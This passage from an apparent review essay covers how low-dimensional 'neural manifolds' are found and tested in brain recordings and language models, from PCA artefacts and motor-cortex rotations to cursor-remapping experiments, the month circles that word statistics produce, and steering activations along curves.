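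Shinn (2023) called such patterns phantom oscillations and showed that they arise when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this result and illustrates that very different datasets can have the same principal components, including a single cloud of points, a set of separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

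Analysts often add to the smoothness. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers usually average over trials or smooth the spike counts before applying PCA, to reduce the effect of noisy spiking.

An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted copies. Suppose that every neuron carries the same brief signal z(t), scaled by its own constant aᵢ. The researchers record the neurons in different sessions, and the signal starts slightly earlier or later in each. Neuron i then has a small time shift τᵢ, and its response is

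yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The shifts add a second pattern, the signal's derivative z′, to a population that carries only one signal. The paper reports components resembling such derivatives in recordings from a working-memory task and describes them as likely artefacts.

The effect can be large. If z is a bell-shaped pulse with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the first three components explain 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the variance. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, they explain 73, 20 and 5 per cent. Plotting the first component against the second gives a closed loop that the population state traces once per pulse.

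In all these examples PCA describes the data's covariance correctly, but a wave or loop in the components does not imply an oscillating mechanism. Similarly, a head-direction population has wave-shaped components even though its cells do not have wave-shaped tuning.

### Are the rotations in motor cortex a by-product?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the rotations that Churchland and colleagues found in motor cortex. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) designed a general test for such findings. A researcher generates many artificial datasets, called surrogates, that share certain simple properties with the recording but are otherwise as random as possible, then runs the same analysis on the recording and the surrogates. If the surrogates show the structure just as strongly, those properties are enough to explain it.

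The surrogate datasets in this test keep the recording's correlations across times, neurons and conditions, so they are as smooth as the recording, their neurons are as redundant, and similar reaches evoke similar activity. Rotational structure was stronger in the motor cortex recording than in the surrogates, so these properties alone do not explain it.

*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different simple explanation. The researchers reanalysed one of Churchland's datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 types of reach, and ordered the neurons by when their average activity peaked. A wave of activity ran down the list in roughly the same order for every reach. They then averaged the activity within the early, middle and late thirds of the list and plotted the three averages against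 one another. The paths curved much as they do in Churchland's analysis. They still curved after the researchers shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, which destroys any coordination between neurons that is specific to one reach.

Lebedev and colleagues also simulated 218 units with no tuning to movement. Each unit produced a bell-shaped burst one millisecond after the unit before it, with a random height for each reach. Churchland's method, jPCA, found circles in this activity, provided that the whole wave started later for some reaches than for others. It found none when all the units peaked together. The researchers also used linear regression to turn the monkey's recorded activity into a figure of eight, and the fit carried over to held-out reaches. They argue that nobody would propose a figure of eight as a mechanism for reaching, even though the mathematics is very similar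 to that of jPCA.

The simulation needed different starting times because jPCA first subtracts each neuron's average across all reaches, which removes any sequence common to every reach. For the same reason, jPCA returned noise when Lebedev and colleagues gave it the shuffled recordings. Lebedev and colleagues treat this as a fault of the method and call the subtraction arbitrary. But the result also supports Churchland's case, because the intact recordings still gave rotations after the subtraction and the shuffled ones did not. The rotations must therefore depend on how neurons change together from one reach to another. These changes may be simple, since delaying the start of the whole wave was enough to produce rotations in the simulation.

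The surrogate test does not rule out Lebedev's explanation either. A sequence depends on which neurons fire when, and correlations among neurons and correlations among times, taken separately, do not determine this. A recording could therefore differ from its surrogates simply because its neurons fire in order.

The earlier paper *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (Seely, Kaufman and colleagues, 2016) looked for a different sign of dynamics. It treated recordings as a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times. If a few external variables drive the neurons, each neuron's activity is a mixture of the same few patterns over conditions and times, so the table is simplest to describe neuron by neuron. If the population follows a linear equation such as ẋ = Mx, its starting state determines everything that follows. Each condition is then a mixture of the same few patterns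 over neurons and times, so the table is simplest to describe condition by condition. Of the existing motor cortex models the paper examined, only dynamical ones had the same structure as the recordings.

This is better evidence than a plot of rotations, because it does not depend on finding a plane in which activity rotates. But a travelling wave might also pass the test. If the wave's starting time varies less between reaches than its arrival time varies between neurons, the reaches will differ less than the neurons do. In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) have since attributed the rotations to travelling waves.

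Sequential activity is compatible with a dynamical system, though. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports strong rotations in a recurrent artificial network trained to respond to either colour or motion, and follows Lebedev in calling them a by-product of sequential activity. Such a network is a dynamical system by construction, and its connections produce the sequence. Lebedev's argument therefore shows only that a picture of rotations cannot establish whether motor cortex is a dynamical system.

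The neuroscientist Mark Humphries describes two views of dimensionality reduction, as a convenient tool for describing data or as a way of finding out how circuits compute. He shows that innocuous-looking choices in the analysis can make the same data seem to support either view.

### High-dimensional recordings from mice

Some large recordings seem to contradict the idea that population activity is low-dimensional. Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed many images to mice and found that the variance of successive components in visual cortex fell slowly, following a power law. A slow fall spreads the variance over many components. In a hypothetical population with 10,000 components, if the variance of the m-th component is proportional to 1/m, the first ten account for 30 per cent of the total variance, and about 6,100 are needed to reach 95 per cent. If it is proportional to 1/m², the first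 ten account for 94 per cent.

Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The number of dimensions they could reliably detect kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of a limit. Keeping only a few components from such a recording would discard reliable activity.

Neither result rules out a low intrinsic dimension, because the curved codes discussed earlier can also span many linear dimensions. Perich compares such a code to a printed page folded into an origami crane, which we have to unfold to read the text.

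The number of detectable dimensions can keep growing without limit as more units are recorded, even when the underlying state is simple. In the ring network that Schmutz and colleagues solved, two numbers describe everything the network does, but its on–off units produce waves of every odd frequency. Suppose we add independent noise to each of N units. The variance along a wave with k cycles is proportional to N/k², with the factor of N arising because every unit contributes to the wave. The noise variance is the same in every direction and does not depend on N. In a long enough recording, a wave therefore stands out from the noise as long as k is below some multiple of √N, so going from 10,000 units to a million would reveal ten times as many waves.

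This example shows that unlimited growth can have a simple cause, but not that it has one in the mouse cortex. Schmutz's own method could not reduce the responses to natural images to a few variables.

### Shapes that persist during sleep

A more demanding test is whether a manifold persists when the animal stops doing the task. While a mouse is awake, the activity of its head-direction cells would form a ring even if each cell responded separately to what the animal saw and felt, because headings form a circle.

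During sleep the head is still and there is no changing view, so if each head-direction cell depended separately on the senses, the cells could fire in any combination. In the simplified four-cell example, the north and south cells might both fire at 40 spikes per second, giving the state (40, 0, 40, 0), which no heading produces and which lies off the loop. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) recorded head-direction cells in sleeping mice and found that during REM sleep the population activity stayed on the same ring as in waking and moved around it as if the animal were turning.

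Neither the limits on task complexity nor the artefacts of smoothing explain this result, because the experimenter did not vary the heading, and smooth but unrelated signals would not reproduce the waking ring. Connections in the brain must keep the cells coordinated, but these need not be connections among the recorded cells, which could receive coordinated input from elsewhere. The ring is also not present in every brain state. In a figure based on the same study, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues show that activity during non-REM sleep does not follow the one-dimensional path it takes in waking.

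The torus formed by grid cells passes a similar test. To recognise a torus in noisy data, researchers use persistent homology, a method that counts holes. They place a ball around every data point and grow all the balls at the same rate. As the balls merge, loops and cavities appear and later fill in, and those that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the underlying shape. A ring has one loop and no cavity, while a torus has one cavity and two independent loops, one round the ring of the doughnut and one round its tube.

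Gardner and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in groups of rat grid cells, both when the rats explored and when they slept. The torus is informative even in waking rats, because a manifold that merely copied the floor of an open box would be a flat sheet with no holes. The torus arises because grid cells of one group repeat their firing at the same spacing, so moving one full step across the grid returns the population to the same state. Perich adds that theorists had predicted the torus before anyone observed it, which makes it harder to dismiss as a shape that analysts happened to find.

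The rotations in motor cortex have not passed a comparable test in the studies described here. The evidence for them comes from activity during the movements they are supposed to explain.

### Templates and averages in language models

Experiments on language models can restrict activity just as simple tasks do. If sentences follow a template like those of Bhalla and colleagues, where only one thing varies, their activations differ mainly because of that thing. When nearby values of it produce similar activations, the activations form a curve, whether or not the model uses the curve.

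Averaging removes still more variation. Six components held 95 per cent of the variance of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that curve consists of 150 averages. If the similarity between averages falls off in the Gaussian way described above, with a width of 15 characters, an equally smooth random curve through 150 points would also need about six or seven components. The low dimension is therefore weak evidence that the model packs counts efficiently into a small space. The experiments that changed the activations are much stronger evidence that the curve matters.

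### Geometry inherited from word statistics

A model can also acquire a circle or a curve from its training text without needing it for any calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how, beginning with word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. They give each word a single vector, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

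If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word, the embedding depends on the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 0.4 if they occur together one and a half times as often as that. An earlier result shows that the principal components of the embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

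For the months, M depends mainly on how far apart two months are. For example, January and February occur together more often than chance by about the same amount as June and July. This matrix has the same form as the covariance matrix of evenly spaced head-direction cells, so its eigenvectors are again waves. The leading pair, a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year, places the months in order around a circle.

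Karkada and colleagues found that the entries of M fall off roughly exponentially with distance. If the year has length 2 and the fall-off has a length σ, the variance of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

1/(1 + π²σ²n²)

With σ equal to half a year, the first wave has nearly four times the variance of the second, so a plot of two components shows a plain circle. Historical years do not form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with ripples from the higher waves. These predictions closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also matched the internal representations of large language models.

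The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and places from curved representations. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

To test whether the circle depends on the months occurring together, Karkada and colleagues removed the entries for pairs of months from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the correct order round a circle. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The information about order came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. The time of year affects so many words that deleting 144 entries out of 625 million hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal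 words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

These circles reflect a regularity in language and exist in the vectors whether or not anyone plots them, unlike phantom oscillations, which are artefacts of PCA. But a table of word counts is enough to produce them, so finding a circle of months in a language model does not show that the model uses it to calculate dates. Language models also add to the structure that word counts produce. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

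### Correlations and superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) connects this explanation with superposition. In the toy model described earlier, features occur independently, so any overlap between their directions is interference that the network must suppress. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can help when features tend to occur together. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so the network's guess improves if "December" slightly activates "Christmas".

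Researchers trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The months formed a circle in the learned directions. The months also formed a circle when the researchers applied PCA directly to the word lists, without a network.

In a still smaller example, the researchers gave an autoencoder 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, and varied the number of dimensions available to store them. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With between six and ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used ReLU to remove the interference, as in the standard account of superposition. With 12, each feature had its own orthogonal direction and the circle disappeared. In the word model, the months also lost their circular arrangement as the number of dimensions grew, but the Roman numerals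 from one to ten kept their order.

Training settings also affect the geometry. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Giving each of d features its own direction of length one adds about d to this penalty, whereas storing only the m main components of the data adds m, which is less. Weight decay therefore favours geometry that reflects the correlations in the data.

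Some circles, however, can't come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number occurred with its neighbours more often than with others. The network still learned a circle, because the sines and cosines of the numbers are useful for the calculation. A second network, trained to give the direction from one American city to another, developed a map of the cities.

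To test whether the networks used these shapes, the researchers kept only the few directions that encoded the sines and cosines, or the map coordinates, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was still 94 per cent on addition and 93 per cent on the map task. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 3 per cent on addition and 22 per cent on the map task.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of geometry apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together in the data. If it does, correlations may be enough to explain the shape. If the features are uncorrelated, the task must have produced it. They have tried this only in small networks and leave more complex models to future work.

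### Controls in studies of language models

The test gives different results for the two best-studied manifolds in language models. Weekdays and months are words, and their circles match the statistics of text. Engels and colleagues showed by intervention that two models use the weekday circle to answer questions, but this does not explain why the circle formed. A model might first learn the circle from word statistics and then use it.

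A character count does not appear as a word in the text, so Haiku has to compute it. The count cannot be obtained from the simple word statistics that Karkada and colleagues analysed, but their mathematics may still explain why the curve ripples, since it applies whenever similarity depends mainly on distance.

The available controls also address different questions:

| Finding | Control | What remains open |
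|---|---|---|
| Circle of months in word embeddings | Removing all pairs of months from the statistics | Whether a large language model trained on text edited in this way would keep the circle |
| Weekday circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Moving the state round the circle and checking the answer | Whether word statistics alone explain the shape |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Removing a random subspace of the same size, and substituting other counts | Whether the curve has fewer dimensions than its smoothness would predict |
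| Circle and map in small networks | Training without correlated inputs, and removing the relevant directions | Whether the distinction can be drawn in large models |

A version of the surrogate test could address the third question. The surrogates would be random curves through 150 points, with the same average similarity between counts as the curve in Haiku. By the estimate above, they would probably have about as many dimensions as Haiku's curve. But there is no reason to expect a single rotation to align a random curve with a second curve for line width, as it does for the counting curve inside Haiku's boundary heads. That alignment is therefore a better sign of a mechanism than the number of dimensions.

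## Do manifolds cause behaviour, or only summarise what the units do?

A manifold can exist in a circuit, and not just in the task or the analysis, without helping the circuit do anything. *The misleading manifold?* (2025), a Bluesky thread, gives a toy example. An input drives neuron 1, and neuron 1 drives the output. Neuron 1 also drives many other neurons, which copy its activity and have no effect on the output. Only neuron 1 turns the input into the output, but a researcher who records all the neurons and applies PCA will find that a few dimensions account for most of the activity, and may conclude that the circuit uses a low-dimensional manifold to produce the output.

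One reader replied that PCA should find a single dimension here, which would in a sense be correct. The thread's author answered that noise and delays could add dimensions, and that many researchers would describe even a one-dimensional result as a line attractor rather than as one neuron acting alone.

### Interventions on the toy circuit

Recordings alone cannot pick out neuron 1, because its copies behave in the same way. Suppose that the circuit has 100 neurons with identical firing rates, and that the output equals the rate of neuron 1. The manifold is then the line in state space on which all 100 rates are equal. An experimenter could change the activity in several ways:

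| Intervention | Distance moved in state space | Distance from the manifold afterwards | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all 100 rates by 1 spike per second | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise only the 99 copies by 1 | 9.95 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Raise only neuron 1 by 1 and hold the copies still | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |

Raising all the rates together keeps the state on the manifold and changes the output, as we would expect if the manifold controlled the output. The other two interventions move the state off the manifold by the same distance, but only the change to neuron 1 affects the output. When changing neuron 1, the experimenter has to hold the copies' rates fixed, because otherwise they would follow neuron 1 and bring the state back to the manifold.

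We therefore need an off-manifold intervention to find out whether this manifold helps cause behaviour. Such interventions are harder to interpret in real circuits because, unlike the toy circuit, a real circuit may not follow the same simple rule in unnatural states as in natural ones. An odd response could mean only that the experimenter pushed the circuit outside its normal range.

Experiments on manifolds can thus support the claim that a circuit cannot easily produce activity off the manifold, that position on the manifold controls behaviour, or that leaving it disrupts the circuit. None of these claims implies the others.

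### Remapping a cursor

In motor cortex, neuroscientists usually can't tell which neurons are like neuron 1, because they don't know exactly how the activity they record produces movement. A brain–computer interface avoids this problem. It converts recorded activity into cursor movement using a formula the experimenters choose, so they know which units control the cursor and how.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used such an interface to test whether a manifold limits what an animal can learn. They recorded 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. Each unit was the activity picked up by one electrode, which can come from more than one neuron. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets while their hands stayed almost still.

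The interface worked in two steps. If **r** is the list of the units' spike counts over a short period, then, leaving out constants and smoothing,

**z** = L**r**, **v** = B**z**

where **v** is the cursor's velocity and **z** is the strength of 10 patterns of activity that the units shared. The matrix L came from factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates activity shared among units from activity specific to each one. The 10 patterns span a flat space, which the researchers called the intrinsic manifold.

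The researchers began each day with a calibration stage, estimating the manifold and finding an "intuitive" mapping that the monkey could use well. After 250 or 400 trials with this mapping, depending on the monkey, they switched to a new one for 400 or 600 trials. A within-manifold remapping changed B, so the usual patterns of activity moved the cursor in different directions. An outside-manifold remapping changed L, so good control required the units to vary together in unfamiliar ways.

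A two-unit example shows the difference. Suppose both units always fire at the same rate and the cursor's upward velocity is r₁ + r₂ − 40, so the cursor rises when each unit fires faster than 20 spikes per second. If the experimenter reverses the sign, the monkey can still raise the cursor by making both units fire more slowly than that. But if the experimenter changes the formula to r₁ − r₂, the cursor won't move until the monkey makes the units fire at different rates. The real outside-manifold mappings were less extreme, since the monkeys' usual activity still moved the cursor.

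Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for a full return to performance under the intuitive mapping. They compared 42 within-manifold sessions with 54 outside-manifold sessions, and both monkeys learned significantly more in the within-manifold sessions. They regained good control under the within-manifold mappings but still performed poorly under the outside-manifold ones. After within-manifold sessions, but not outside-manifold ones, the monkeys briefly performed worse when the intuitive mapping returned. Such a drop is a common sign of learning, because a newly learned habit interferes with the old one.

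The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The two kinds of remapping impaired performance equally at first, and the new mappings were at similar angles to the old one in state space. Learning them would also have required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual units. This last control matters most here because it rules out the amount of retuning each unit needed as the explanation for the difference. The difference depended on whether the units had to change their relations to one another.

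The researchers left out sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new mapping. For one monkey, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions and 2 of 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey gave up because it was failing, these exclusions would have made the difference between the two kinds of session look smaller than it was. The choice of 10 dimensions does not seem to have been critical. The best estimate varied between 4 and 16 from day to day, but a 10-dimensional model fitted about as well as the best one on 89 per cent of days.

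### What the cursor experiment establishes

The Transmitter's essay on manifolds calls this experiment a breakthrough and a causal demonstration that manifolds constrain activity. Sadtler and colleagues also concluded that low-dimensional descriptions can reveal "causal constraints" as well as help visualise data. The evidence for a constraint is strong. In an ordinary recording, low-dimensional activity may mean only that the task was simple, but here the researchers rewarded the monkeys for producing activity outside the manifold, and the monkeys mostly failed to do so within a session.

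But the toy circuit would also pass this test. If the experimenter made the cursor's velocity depend on the difference between neurons 2 and 3, the animal could not move the cursor, because both neurons copy neuron 1. The manifold would limit learning even though it played no part in the circuit's normal output. The cursor experiment therefore shows what activity motor cortex can readily produce, but it doesn't show that the spinal cord or the muscles respond to the manifold rather than to particular cells. Whether such a limit counts as a cause depends on one's account of causation, which the next section discusses.

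Sadtler and colleagues suggested that the shared patterns may reflect the basic units of voluntary control better than single neurons do. The results fit this idea, since the monkeys could more easily change how they used the patterns than the patterns themselves. But the same results would follow if the monkeys controlled a few inputs to motor cortex and each neuron simply responded to those inputs.

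The constraint could come from the connections within motor cortex or from its inputs. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, explored the first possibility by simulating three kinds of network in which the connections directly determined the manifold. The networks needed much larger changes in connection strength to produce patterns outside the manifold than to produce new patterns within it, which would explain why learning to produce outside patterns is slow. Other simulations, which changed only the inputs to a network, also produced different amounts of learning for the two kinds of remapping, so the behavioural difference does not show where the constraint lies.

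Some models reproduce a different effect from the one Sadtler found in monkeys. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a recurrent network that moved a simulated cursor to eight targets. Rotating the network's activity away from the manifold disrupted its performance, but rotating it within the manifold did not. In the monkeys, both remappings were equally disruptive at first, and only the later learning differed. The model supports the idea that alignment with the manifold matters, but it does not explain the result that made Sadtler's experiment convincing.

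It is also unclear how far the estimated manifold depended on the cursor task. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites evidence that the same manifold may underlie several skilled wrist and grasping movements. If the manifold had been only a product of the cursor task, the monkeys should have found it easier to produce neural activity outside it when the task changed.

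### Fixed repertoires, slow learning and one-way sequences

In 2018 the same group examined how monkeys learn within-manifold remappings, adding data from a third monkey. The monkeys reused patterns they already produced but assigned them to different movements, so a pattern that had previously gone with an attempt to move left might now go with an attempt to move up. The recordings did not match two other possible strategies. The most effective strategy would have been to produce new patterns within the manifold that moved the cursor quickly under the new mapping. The other was to strengthen activity along dimensions that now had less influence on the cursor and weaken it along dimensions that had more.

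This strategy, which the researchers called reassociation, limits how well a monkey can perform, because the existing patterns may not include the ones that would move the cursor fastest. It also changes what Sadtler's result means. The intrinsic manifold is a 10-dimensional flat space, but during a session the monkeys could use only the part of it that their activity already covered.

In 2019 the group reported that monkeys could overcome this limit and learn outside-manifold mappings with several days of practice, helped by training that increased the difficulty in steps. New patterns of activity appeared and caused the better control. The researchers could be confident of this because the interface determined exactly how activity moved the cursor. Sadtler and colleagues had expected that several days of practice might help, and had suggested that the manifold might grow or change its orientation.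 A manifold estimated on one day is therefore better evidence of what an animal can learn within hours than of what it can ever learn.

*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) later tested whether the *order* of states is also constrained. It used an interface to challenge monkeys to reverse the natural sequence of activity in their motor cortex. The monkeys already produced each state in the sequence, so a constraint on states alone would not have prevented the reversal. They could not do it, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers gave them visual feedback on how to break the natural sequence and offered a reward for doing so.

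This is evidence for the kind of dynamical system that Churchland and colleagues proposed, in which the population's present state strongly influences its next one. It is stronger evidence than the rotations they found during reaching, because here the monkeys had a reason to produce a different sequence. But it does not show that a rotation is the right description. If the connections in motor cortex made cells fire in a fixed order, as in the travelling waves that Lebedev and colleagues described, that order would also be hard to reverse.

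Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, commented that these dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes, and described the result as showing that activity over time cannot change *rapidly*. Given the 2019 findings, monkeys might still learn to reverse a sequence with longer training.

### Stimulating chosen neurons

The cursor experiments changed the effects of neural activity, but the monkeys still produced the activity themselves. Testing whether a manifold has its own dynamics requires changing the activity directly, as Vinograd and colleagues (2024) did in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They studied cells in the mouse hypothalamus, a region involved in aggression, where earlier work had suggested that activity moved along an approximate line attractor as an aggressive state built up.

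The researchers held each mouse's head still while it watched other mice fight, and recorded many cells at once with a microscope. They identified which cells contributed most to movement along the line, then activated chosen cells with patterned light. When they activated cells that contributed to the line, the population kept a trace of each pulse of light, and successive pulses pushed its activity further along the line. When they pushed activity away from the line, it quickly returned.

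The toy circuit would not behave like this because it has no connections that sustain activity, so a change in neuron 1 or its copies would disappear as soon as the stimulation stopped. The results are therefore good evidence that the line attractor reflects how the circuit works and is more than a correlation between recordings. They do not show that position on the line controls aggression, because the key measurements were of neural activity, not attacks.

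Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single cells and found that the cells contributing to the line attractor had selective functional connections with one another. The attractor was more stable in mice where these connections were stronger. An explanation of why activity persists therefore has to refer to particular cells and their connections, although an explanation of where the activity goes next can refer to the line.

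A single cortical neuron can also affect behaviour. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when they felt weak electrical stimulation of the cortical area that processes touch from the whiskers. When the researchers then made one neuron at a time fire a short burst of spikes, the rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation. The effect varied greatly between cells, and on average the burst caused a response in about 5 per cent of trials.

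This result contradicts the idea that only large populations can influence behaviour. But it does not show that each neuron has its own meaning, since the researchers had trained the rats to notice unusual activity in this area. The result also fits a population account, because a burst in one neuron moves the population's state along that neuron's axis, and other neurons then respond. The rat's decision may depend on that wider response. The Transmitter's essay, which favours manifolds, accepts that small numbers of specific neurons can be essential, for example in recalling a memory.

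### Steering language models along a curve

Researchers can set a language model's activations to any value, including values the model would never produce. This has made it easier to compare on-manifold and off-manifold interventions. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues moved activations from one point on a curve to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between two points, and whether it matters if the path follows the curve.

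Their question is about linear steering, a common method in which researchers add a multiple of one vector to a model's activations to change its output. Adding more of the vector moves the activation along a straight line. If the model represents weekdays on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle. On a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of that line is only 22 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, so the activation there contains little information about the day.

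Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average outputs, each a list of probabilities with one for each possible answer and one for everything else. They first took the square root of each probability, so that the ordinary distance between two lists is a sensible measure of how much the outputs differ.

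They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along the activation curve or along a straight line, for every pair of starting and ending values. To score each path, they measured how far the resulting outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. For a single output p and its closest match q on that curve, the distance was

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. The table shows these scores, along with the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve:

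| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | Departure from natural outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on straight paths as on paths that followed the curve. Following the curve shifted the model's answer gradually from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On straight paths, the probability tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some paths, all unrelated tokens combined were more probable than any single valid answer.

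The same pattern appeared with quantities that the model could not have learned in training. In one task, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on it. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted column but barely changed the row, and moving them along the other did the reverse. This is some evidence that such geometry does not merely copy word statistics from the training data, although the random walk supplied its own statistics.

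### Why on-manifold steering has an advantage

These results show that the path taken through activation space affects the model's output, but they are weaker evidence that the model computes with the curve. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which come from prompts where those are the correct answers, while a straight path misses those averages. If the model's answer depends on the replaced activation, the model should output Tuesday and Wednesday along the curved path. The scoring also favours the curve, because it rewards outputs that resemble natural ones.

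The choice of layer makes this correspondence less surprising. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an activation at layer 28 can affect only a few more layers before the output. Distances there might match distances between outputs even if earlier layers computed the answer in some other way. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs rather than intermediate steps in a calculation, and that intermediate steps matter more for many uses.

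A useful comparison would be a path made of short straight lines from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday. It would pass through the same natural states without following the curve between them. If this path worked as well as the curve, the advantage would come from passing through natural states rather than from the curve's exact shape. The difference is greatest for weekdays, where the states are far apart and where *Spokes, not a Ring* questioned whether ordinary text produces activations between the days.

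The researchers' reverse test is more informative. They started with a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did. For weekdays, months and letters, R² was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24.

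This suggests that natural outputs require activations with roughly the natural shape. However, the search covered only the 32 directions in which activations varied most across the task's prompts. The comparison also ignored directions in which the original curve barely extends, so a path could leave the manifold in one of them without lowering its score. In the toy circuit, such a measure could miss the kind of off-manifold change that identifies neuron 1.

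The study's video-model experiment has a similar problem. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict images of a car moving in a valley, and found that its activations formed a curve ordered by the car's position. They reported a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances along the output curve, but only 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, they calculated the "output" probabilities from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, so the close match is partly a result of this definition. The network's images are better evidence, since the car moved smoothly when the activations followed the curve but became blurred or ambiguous when they followed a straight line.

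Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that coordinates on manifolds are the right units for causal analysis. Their experiments support the narrower claim that these coordinates are a good way to control outputs that correspond directly to the represented quantity. They have not yet tested the method on more abstract behaviour, such as refusing requests, where researchers do not know in advance how to order the possible states.

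### Unnatural activations and hidden pathways

Many common interventions push a network's states outside their natural range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why this can mislead researchers even when an intervention appears to succeed. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another. Combining (r, 0) with (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

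Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three standard methods, which were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and exchanging learned subspaces between prompts. All three produced distributions that differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from one another. The methods can still be valid, because a change in directions that later layers ignore can't affect the output, just as changes in two motor neurons can cancel before they reach a muscle.

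In other cases, the change activates parts of the network that natural inputs never use. The paper gives a small example with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network reports class A if the three units add up to more than zero. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

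| State | Inputs | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
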